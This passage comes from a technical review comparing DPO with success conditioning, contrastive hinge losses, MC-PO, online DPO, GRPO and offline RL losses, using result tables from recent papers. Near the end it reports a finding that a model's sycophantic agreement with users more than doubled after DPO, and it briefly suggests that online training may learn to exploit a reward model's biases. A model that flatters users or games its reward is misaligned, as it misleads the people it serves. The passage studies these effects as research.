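This agrees with Pan and colleagues' formula, because dividing an answer's share of the passed answers by its share of the failed ones gives a value proportional to Q / (1 − Q). The table compares the ideal results. Its third row is success conditioning with an added contrast between passed and failed answers.

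| Model | 102 | 112 | 92 | Off-topic | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Success conditioning | 0.720 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.72 |
| Success conditioning with contrast | 0.760 | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.949 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.87 |
| DPO, β = 5 | 0.571 | 0.311 | 0.089 | 0.030 | 0.62 |

DPO's ideal result beats success conditioning if β is below about 2.5. At the common setting of β = 0.1, it would give 102 almost all the probability and reach 0.90, the highest success possible with this judge. But that would require a gap of 30 between the log-ratios of 102 and 112, and a real run would probably stop long before reaching it.

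In principle, weighted sampling could reach any of these DPO results with SFT alone. For β = 1, the developer would draw each of the model's answers with weight Q / (1 − Q), where Q is the answer's pass rate. This favours 102 over 112 by a factor of 21, compared with a factor of 3 under success conditioning, so DPO's advantage in the table comes from steeper weights. But the developer would have to know each answer's pass rate, and a long answer usually appears in the file once, with a single verdict, which is all that success conditioning and DPO need.

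### Adding contrast to success conditioning

Sarangi and Sinha study two losses that combine success conditioning with a contrast. Let y₊ be an answer that passed and y₋ one that failed. The plain version is

max(0, δ − log π(y₊ | x) + log π(y₋ | x)) − λ · log π(y₊ | x)

The first part of the loss, called a hinge, pushes the two answers apart until the log-probability of y₊ exceeds that of y₋ by a target gap δ, after which the hinge is zero. The second part is the SFT loss with a weight of λ. The reference version replaces the log-probabilities in the hinge with the log-ratios that DPO uses. DPO's loss is a smooth form of the hinge that never reaches zero, and Sarangi and Sinha extend their main results to it.

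They prove that when λ and δ are large enough, both versions achieve higher expected success than success conditioning. The exception is when all the answers that ever pass have the same pass rate. With a large δ, no pair reaches its target, so the hinge pushes on every pair with equal force and the SFT term limits how far the model moves. If every answer passes at least occasionally, the result is

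π₊ + (π₊ − π₋) / λ

where π₋ is the distribution of failed answers. In the example, π₋ is 0.08 for 102, 0.56 for 112, 0.27 for 92 and 0.09 for the off-topic reply. With λ = 16, the probability of 102 is 0.72 + 0.64 / 16 = 0.76, as in the table. The proof guarantees this result if δ is at least 3.3 in the reference version or 5.4 in the plain one. A smaller λ gives a larger gain, up to an expected success of 0.78 near λ = 8, where the formula reduces the probability of 92 to zero.

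If the judge never makes mistakes, the contrast adds nothing. With a program that always passes the answer 102 and fails every other answer, success conditioning is ideal because the trained model gives only correct answers. Sarangi and Sinha acknowledge that their theory therefore does not explain gains from wrong answers in mathematics, such as those Setlur and colleagues measured. Those gains must come from something the theory leaves out, such as limited data or parameters shared between answers.

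### When contrast does harm

A small target gap can make a good model worse. Suppose a model gives only two answers, 102 with probability 0.8 and 112 with probability 0.2. The careless judge passes 102 at a rate of 0.9 and 112 at a rate of 0.3, so expected success is 0.78. The table shows the results of training on the hinge with δ = 0.5 and no SFT term.

| Method | Probability of 102 | Expected success |
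|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Plain hinge | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Reference hinge | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Success conditioning | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The plain hinge loss fails because the judge sometimes passes 112 and fails 102. Pairs that correctly prefer 102 stop affecting training once its log-probability is 0.5 higher than that of 112, but pairs that prefer 112 keep reducing the difference. The difference was 1.39 before training, so training reduces it.

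The reference hinge prevents this by measuring the gap from the starting model. Sarangi and Sinha prove that, for any λ and δ, its ideal result is at least as good as the starting model. In this example, it still does worse than success conditioning, which triples the odds of 102 against 112 (0.9 / 0.3 = 3), while a target gap of 0.5 multiplies them by only 1.65. Success conditioning still does better after the SFT term is added, whatever the value of λ, as long as δ is below log 3, or 1.10.

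DPO has the same weakness when β is large. If two answers are equally likely at first and pass at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, DPO's optimum is worse than success conditioning whenever β is above 2. Adding an SFT term cannot change that, because its gradient is zero at the success-conditioned model, so the contrastive term alone determines whether the optimum lies above or below that model. Adding a target gap δ does help, and at β = 4 a gap of about 0.71 is enough for DPO to match success conditioning.

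The version with a reference model does at least as well as the plain one when the starting model ranks answers in the same order as the judge, and the plain version does at least as well when that order is reversed. These comparisons treat a whole answer as one decision. In tasks with several decisions, the value of an early step depends on later steps, which training also changes. Sarangi and Sinha construct such a task in which success conditioning beats both combined losses at every finite λ and every δ.

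### The ranking of methods depends on the metric

Sarangi and Sinha tested the methods on generative retrieval, where a language model finds documents by writing short identifiers for them. They used BART-large on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.84 million passages, and started from three checkpoints of one training run, which they call early, midpoint and final. A separate model, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, scored each passage's relevance, and these scores determined how often an identifier counted as a success.

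The two measures of success are expected reward and beam reward. Expected reward is the average score of identifiers sampled from the model, so it depends on how the model distributes probability across all identifiers. Beam reward is the average score of the identifiers found by a search for the most probable outputs, so it depends on those the model ranks highest. The table gives averages over three seeds.

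| Method | Expected reward, early | Expected reward, final | Beam reward, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.438 |
| Success conditioning | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.417 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 | 0.474 |
| DPO with SFT term | 0.527 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| Plain hinge with SFT term | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.476 |
| Reference hinge with SFT term | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.486 |

Success conditioning gets higher expected reward than DPO but lower beam reward. The two measures can favour different methods because a model can rank good answers above bad ones and still give most of its probability to other outputs, as in likelihood displacement. A chatbot that samples one answer would therefore do better with success conditioning, while a search engine that shows users a ranked list would do better with DPO.

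At the early checkpoint, the model trained with DPO had a lower expected reward than the model it started from. In theory, the optimum of the DPO loss should never score lower than the starting model. The trained network was therefore some way from that optimum, and the formulas above are a better guide to the optimum of each loss than to the result of a training run.

The combined hinge losses did best on both measures, but their lead over DPO may partly reflect tuning. Each result is the best of 45 combinations of the target gap δ and the weight on the SFT term, chosen on validation data. The plots for the whole grid still support the main theorem, since expected reward exceeded that of success conditioning when both δ and the SFT weight were large. Small target gaps gave good Recall@100 (the share of relevant passages among the first 100 results) when the SFT weight was low, but recall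 fell quickly as that weight increased. Larger gaps worked best with a moderate SFT weight.

### SFT on selected code

Code completion gives a more extreme comparison, because the small models that suggest code in an editor often invent methods, parameters, variables or imports that do not exist. For *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues collected about 400,000 gaps in real code, each with the developer's own completion. Three larger models then wrote plausible but wrong completions containing these kinds of errors.

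The researchers selected about 100,000 pairs, each with a correct and a wrong completion, from about 2.5 million wrong completions. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with SFT on only the correct completions, and with DPO and ORPO on the full pairs. The table gives the share of completions that exactly matched the developer's. Delulu tests for the same four kinds of error, and the other two columns show results on general completion tests.

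| Method | Delulu, 3 billion | Delulu, 7 billion | API calls, 7 billion | Single Python lines, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 42.9% | 53.9% | 40.2% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 61.7% | 72.6% | 57.3% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 8.5% |

SFT matched ORPO without using the wrong completions, while DPO made the models much worse on these tests. The smaller model was an exception on some general tests, such as gaps of several Python lines, where it scored 19.5% with DPO and 11.0% with SFT.

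Erfanian and colleagues blame DPO's collapse mainly on its failure to learn where a completion should end. On Delulu, this seems to explain only a small part of the collapse. When they cut each output to the correct number of lines, DPO's score rose from 24.2% to 25.8% with the larger model and from 13.3% to 16.9% with the smaller one. Likelihood displacement is a plausible alternative explanation, because many of the wrong completions differ from the correct ones by a single name. ORPO includes an SFT loss, which would have limited any fall in the probability of the correct completions. Poor settings could also have contributed to DPO's collapse, since the paper reports only one DPO result for each model size.

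The experiment also provides little evidence about weighting errors by difficulty. Erfanian and colleagues attribute SFT's success partly to selecting hard examples, but they built the main training set with quotas for each programming language, type of error and source repository. They tested difficulty separately, using three models to judge whether each wrong completion looked correct. They grouped the examples by how many of the models judged the wrong completion to look correct, then trained on 5,000 correct completions from each of three groups.

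Delulu scores were 32.7% for the easy group, 37.4% for the medium group and 37.7% for the hard group. The medium and hard groups therefore scored about five points higher than the easy group, but all three models scored below the untrained model's 42.9%. In earlier runs with about 16,600 examples per group, the scores were within one point of each other. Choosing examples by difficulty may matter only when there are too few for the method to work.

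### Choosing which errors enter DPO pairs

The other use of weighted sampling keeps DPO's loss and changes the rejected answers. Researchers were interested in the choice of rejected answers before the current methods appeared. Tajwar and colleagues argued in the title of a 2024 paper that preference training should use "suboptimal, on-policy data", and Sarangi and Sinha cite them for the finding that negative examples can improve how training redistributes probability.

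Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, offer a rule for choosing the errors. Their method, Monte-Carlo-based preference optimisation (MC-PO), starts with one chosen answer and several rejected candidates for each prompt. It then repeats three steps:

1. The current model computes each candidate's implicit reward, rᵢ, which is β times its log-ratio.
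2. The program gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(rᵢ) and draws one at random according to the weights.
3. The model trains on the chosen answer and the drawn one with DPO's loss.

The rule comes from a loss that compares the chosen answer with all the candidates at once:

loss = −log [exp(r₀) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_M))]

Here r₀ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer. With a single rejected answer, this is DPO's loss. With several, the gradient pushes each one down in proportion to exp(rᵢ), so sampling errors in proportion to exp(rᵢ) gives the same relative pushes on average. MC-PO also applies DPO's scaling factor, which is larger for errors with a high implicit reward, so an error's difficulty affects both how often it is sampled and how strongly it is pushed down.

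MC-PO's formula favours errors whose probability has fallen least since training began, although Chen and colleagues describe the selected errors as those the current model is likely to produce. At the start every log-ratio is zero, so MC-PO draws 112 and 92 equally often even though the model writes 112 far more often. Suppose training then lowers the log-ratio of 112 to −4 and that of 92 to −1. With β = 0.1, MC-PO now draws 92 in 57% of cases and 112 in 43%. This shift towards the error whose probability has fallen less can be much stronger for long answers, whose log-ratios differ more.

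In the experiments, the DPO baseline drew its rejected answers uniformly at random from the same candidates. The first two models in the table trained on Nectar, which has seven ranked answers from various models for each prompt. The third trained on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The scores are win rates against GPT-4, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
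|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

MC-PO scored higher in all six comparisons. The largest gaps, with Mistral, are smaller than the standard deviation of the DPO runs, so they may be largely due to one or two bad runs. The gains of two to four points with the second model are a better estimate of MC-PO's advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the last model gained less on Arena-Hard because its candidates, all written by the same model, were too similar.

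Choosing errors well helped more than using more of them. The second model scored 34.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 59.6 on Arena-Hard when trained with DPO on every available pair, about the same as with one random error per prompt, although training took four times as long. With three errors per prompt, random selection scored 34.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and MC-PO 37.4. Always picking the candidate with the lowest weight gave poor scores that varied widely between runs.

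Another test shows that training suffers when the rejected answer is too close to the chosen one. Chen and colleagues added a copy of the chosen answer with two tokens swapped to each set of candidates. When DPO always used this copy as the rejected answer, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 1.1. DPO with random selection scored 23.6 and MC-PO scored 29.0. Both had scored higher without the copies, so MC-PO reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The copy's log-ratio is likely to stay close to the chosen answer's, in which case MC-PO's rule would give the copy a high weight.

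### Sampling and loss weights in one method

*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to comparing DPO, loss weights and weighted sampling. Its method, MetaAPO, uses one weight both to choose which prompts to sample and to scale the loss. A small network takes a measure of how well the current model fits a stored UltraFeedback pair and outputs a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the model writes eight new answers to that prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair. Training then multiplies the DPO loss by w for the stored pair and by 1 − w for the new one.

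Yang and colleagues also replaced each use of the weight separately. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with length-adjusted scores for AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Prompts given new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 25.2 | 28.9 | None |
| MetaAPO | 43.2 | 43.9 | 58% |
| Prompts chosen at random | 38.5 | 37.3 | 50% |
| New answers for every prompt | 42.0 | 40.2 | 100% |
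| Equal loss weights | 37.7 | 39.2 | 67% |

Choosing prompts at random lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points, and using equal loss weights lowered it by 5.5. On Arena-Hard, random prompts lowered the score by 6.6 points and equal loss weights by 4.7. Using the weight to choose prompts and using it in the loss seem to help by similar amounts.

However, the methods did not train on the same errors. The sampling rule determines which prompts get new answers, so changing it also changes the training data, and the DPO baseline was trained on no new answers. Much of weighted sampling's 18-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 probably comes from the new answers, since even the version that chose prompts at random led by 13 points.

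A direct test would compare two weighted runs on the same pairs, with unweighted DPO as the baseline. One run would multiply each pair's loss by its weight, and the other would sample pairs in proportion to the same weights. If the weights average 1 and the steps are small, the two weighted runs should produce similar models. Because their average updates are the same, a large difference would suggest an effect of noise or of repeating pairs.

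## How does DPO now compare with online training and newer offline methods?

Versions of DPO that collect new answers during training have beaten offline DPO by about five points on a mathematics test and by more on chat tests. They do not need new answers at every step. One multilingual study, however, found that online DPO did slightly worse than offline DPO. Newer offline methods have also beaten DPO on mathematics, by about four points in a comparison that tuned DPO's settings. Some developers of open models still use DPO as a middle stage between SFT and reinforcement learning.

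### Errors missing from a stored file

Suppose a file pairs 102 only with 112. In the earlier softmax model, DPO training on this pair has raised 102's score by 2 and lowered 112's by 2.

| | 102 | 112 | 92 | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| After DPO | 0.921 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.016 |

The wrong answer 112 initially accounted for 67% of the model's errors. It now accounts for 21%, while 92, a wrong answer that is not in the file, accounts for 59%. New answers from the current model would include 92 as often as the model now gives it.

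Training can also create errors that were rare when the data was collected. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the probability of answers outside the pair rose to 0.846. If that model wrote eight new answers, about seven would fall outside the pair. A verifier would fail them, and the next update could lower their probability. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports such a case with output formats. Offline DPO with a low β stopped reliably producing the required format, while an online method kept a 100% success rate even without a KL penalty, because every malformed answer immediately earned a reward of −1.

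New answers also need new labels. If a reward model supplies them, online DPO inherits that model's bias, as *Ultra-DPO* (2026) points out.

### From offline DPO to GRPO

Online DPO repeats the following steps:

1. A copy of the model, called the generator, writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A verifier or reward model scores them.
3. The program picks a better and a worse answer to each prompt as a preference pair.
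4. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. The program copies the updated parameters to the generator.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe each schedule by s, the number of training updates between copies of the trained model's weights to the generator. Fully online DPO has s = 1, and offline DPO never copies the weights. Semi-online DPO lies between them, for example with s = 100. Iterative DPO copies less often, usually training on the whole dataset before it generates new answers. A larger s lets the generator write many answers in parallel while training continues.

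Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) became widely used after its success in training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It learns from every sampled answer, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Suppose the model answers 17 × 6 eight times, with three answers of 102, four of 112 and one of 92. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.375, so each 102 has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong answer has −0.375. GRPO changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, so in total it pushes against 112 four times as strongly as against 92. The original method also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it limits the updates when the answers come from a slightly older version of the model.

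GRPO and DPO are similar. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every GRPO advantage is zero and DPO cannot form a pair. With two answers, one right and one wrong, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so GRPO's update points in the same direction as DPO's. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that two-answer GRPO is equivalent to online DPO.

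### The same loss with fresher answers

Lanchantin and colleagues compared these schedules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they used NuminaMath problems and a verifier to check the answers. For chat, they used 1,000 real user requests and a reward model to score the answers, taking the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The starting model wrote the offline answers, so they were on-policy when training began and then went out of date. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, and the newer GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

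| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

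In training on mathematics, answers the model had generated up to 100 updates earlier worked as well as fresh ones. Online DPO and GRPO performed equally well on mathematics, and each scored higher than the other on one of the chat tests. GRPO needed eight answers per prompt to do this well. With four, it scored 55.7 on Math500.

Offline and online training differed in more than the use of new answers. In the mathematics runs, the online and semi-online versions updated the reference model, while the offline version kept it fixed. The chat runs all kept the reference model fixed, but 1,500 updates amount to about 47 passes over the 1,000 prompts. Offline DPO would have repeated the same pairs on each pass, so part of the online lead may come from avoiding that repetition. The size of the gains also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval 2, online DPO raised the score from 32.0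 to 62.8, a much smaller increase than the one in the table.

Online training also caused problems. When the researchers did not update the reference model during mathematics training, answers could become extremely short and accuracy fell. The model's next-token probabilities also became concentrated on fewer tokens in every online and semi-online mathematics run. However, the chosen answers did not become much less likely, and adding an SFT term to keep their probability from falling gave no benefit.

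Large-scale systems often resemble the semi-online version even when developers call them online. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, explain that generating long solutions is slow, so the model often trains on answers from its older versions. GRPO uses probability ratios to correct for the mismatch between versions, but these ratios can become unstable when the answers are too old. Some newer methods, including A*-PO and OAPL, drop the ratios and use a squared loss similar to CBPO's.

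### Where online training helped less

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared iterative DPO with several other ways of learning from new answers. One was rejection sampling, or RAFT, which repeats success conditioning with new answers each time. RAFT++ refines this by correcting for answers that came from a slightly older version of the model. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

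| Method | Math500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |

Iterative DPO trailed plain RAFT by 3.5 points on average, but almost all of that gap came from Minerva Math. It was 1.4 points behind on one of the other two tests and 0.7 ahead on the other. Xiong and colleagues ran iterative DPO only on this model, and with different software from the other methods. The result is so only weak evidence that DPO's loss function is worse, especially as online DPO matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

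The study also found that GRPO outperformed a simpler online method mainly because it ignores prompts that the model always gets wrong. Training on these prompts hurt performance, and DPO with a verifier ignores them too. RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly lost variety and GRPO overtook it.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found a small advantage for offline DPO over online DPO in *CROCO*. They trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on its own answers, scored by an external reward model. The offline version had 64 answers to each prompt. It used the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer and the one scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected answer. The online version generated 16 answers at a time and used the same reward model. On Danish tests, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain, while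 online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training creates a feedback loop in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's biases. They also cite Pan and colleagues' proof that online DPO reduces to SFT, but that proof assumes the chosen answers stay fixed, and online DPO normally replaces both answers in a pair. An external reward model can't be the whole explanation either, because Lanchantin and colleagues saw large gains with one in their chat experiments.

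The tests may explain more of the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues measured chat quality, which is close to what their reward model scores. The Danish tests cover skills such as reading comprehension and grammar, which a general reward model measures only indirectly. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained with online DPO on chat requests alone, as the Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both chat and maths raised it to 57.3.

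The smaller number of answers may also have weakened the online version. If reward scores follow a bell curve, 64 answers include on average about 1.5 that are at least two standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.4 for 16 answers. Zhang and colleagues call their result suggestive because it covers one language and uses fewer answers.

A strong starting model leaves less to gain from either approach. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) started with a model that already scored 94.0% on GSM8K. The model scored 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO, but only 87.3% after training with GRPO's loss on a fixed set of answers. On a harder competition test, online GRPO scored 20.0% and DPO 13.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

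The choice of online method matters too. Li tested three versions of GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only one scored higher than DPO on GSM8K. The other two scored 39.6% and 5.2%, the latter far below the untrained model's 31.2%. Li ran no online methods on the two larger models, so the study cannot show whether the advantage of online training persists as models grow.

### Future Policy Approximation

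Some researchers have kept the stored answers and changed the loss. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, start from a method they call Off-RL, which gives each correct solution a reward R of +1 and each wrong one a reward of −1. It then maximises the average of

R · π(y | x)^(1/length)

where the second factor is the geometric mean of the solution's token probabilities. The update for each solution is proportional to this mean, so the push against a wrong solution weakens as it becomes less likely.

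Oh and colleagues argue that the push weakens too late, when training may already have made the steps shared with correct solutions less likely. Future Policy Approximation (FPA) therefore weights each update by a forecast of the model's later probabilities. For each token, the forecast is

proportional to π · (π / π_ref)^λ

which extends the change since the start of training. Treat each answer to 17 × 6 as one token, and suppose training has moved 102 from 0.40 to 0.60 and 112 from 0.40 to 0.20. With λ = 2, the forecast is 0.84 for 102 and 0.03 for 112. FPA then pushes 112 down with about one sixth of Off-RL's weight.

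For this comparison, each model wrote eight solutions to every problem in the MATH training set, and problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong were discarded. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. RPO adds an SFT term to DPO's loss.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
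| SFT on correct solutions | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| RPO | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| A*-PO, offline version | 44.8 | 46.0 | 29.6 |
| Off-RL | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

FPA had the highest average with all three models. Over three seeds with Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA averaged 50.9 and DPO averaged 47.0, a larger gap than the variation between runs. Of the older methods, DPO was the best with this model and close to the best with Llama.

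Oh and colleagues gave DPO comparable tuning only on Qwen3-4B-Base, where they tried four learning rates and four values of β and used the best of each in the main comparison. Doubling the learning rate from its best value lowered DPO's average from 47.9 to 34.6. They did not test β below 0.05 or tune it together with the learning rate. For the other two models, they report a search over FPA's λ but none over DPO's β, so FPA's lead there is less certain.

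FPA also needs tuning. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 48.7 at λ = 1, slightly above DPO's 47.9, but four of the other values tested gave scores below DPO's, between 46.2 and 47.4. FPA clearly beat DPO only at λ = 2, which the researchers had selected on separate validation problems. On programming tests with this model, FPA's lead was smaller, at 41.6 to 40.2 over three seeds.

The main argument for staying offline is that it takes less compute. On two processors, FPA reached 73% on Math500 in about three hours, including one hour to generate the solutions it trained on. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, needed about 17 hours to reach a similar score. DPO, trained on the same solutions as FPA, scored 69.4%.

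### PCL-Reasoner-V1.5

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied the Off-RL loss to a much larger model in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on 666,000 mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The model then wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 difficult questions, and another language model checked them. After filtering, the offline stage used 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong answers. They tested on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

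| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| After offline training | 90.9% | 85.6% |

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the gains amount to about 1.6 and 0.4 problems. Answers also became 36% longer on the first test and 53% longer on the second. The results show that a strong model can still improve from a fixed set of its own right and wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues ran neither DPO nor online training on the same data, so their results do not show an advantage over either. The best evidence comparing this loss with DPO comes from Oh and colleagues, who found the two level over three seeds with Qwen3-4B-Base (46.7 for Off-RL and 47.0 for DPO). Lu and colleagues acknowledge that offline training depends on the best answers in its dataset and cannot keep discovering more complex solutions, and they recommend it for models that are already strong. Offline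 training can also reuse one set of answers across many runs, so testing different settings takes little compute.

### Which developers still use DPO?

Four technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe different sequences of training stages after pretraining. In the table, RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually GRPO or PPO with a verifier.

| Model | Year of report | Training stages |
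|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 | 2026 | SFT, offline training with Off-RL |
| Mellum 2 | 2026 | SFT, RLVR |

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tested five learning rates for DPO before moving on to reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning in its reasoning models because reinforcement learning brought larger improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. It also reports that most recent open reasoning models use only some of these three stages.

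Olmo 3's preference pairs differ from the on-policy pairs used in most of the experiments above. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs had labels from a GPT model, and 10,000 contained conversations with several turns. The study also found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. DPO on the GPT-labelled pairs alone produced a lower rate than DPO on the pairs from the large and small models, so the choice of pairs accounts for part of the increase.

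Mellum 2 goes directly from SFT to a variant of GRPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can check the answer to every training prompt, so the developers need no reward model. This weakens the case for a preference stage, since a verifier can label new answers as easily as stored ones. Oh and colleagues report that LG AI Research adopted a different offline loss, SimPER, for large-scale training. They show that SimPER is a special case of Off-RL.

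These examples confirm that DPO was still in use in 2025 and that some newer models were trained without it. The examples are too few to show how common either choice is, particularly among companies that do not publish their training methods.

### DPO as a research baseline

A developer who stops using DPO in production may still need it as a baseline. Oh and colleagues compared FPA with DPO because both can learn from the same stored solutions, so the result shows what the new loss adds. Offline DPO is too weak a baseline for a method that generates new answers, since semi-online DPO scored 5.2 points higher than offline DPO on Math500 with the same loss. A fairer comparison would train DPO on new answers generated on the same schedule and labelled by the same verifier.

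Researchers' attention has also shifted away from DPO. Lambert calls it one of several interchangeable optimisers in modern training, and recalls that work on DPO in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025 and tool use did in 2026.
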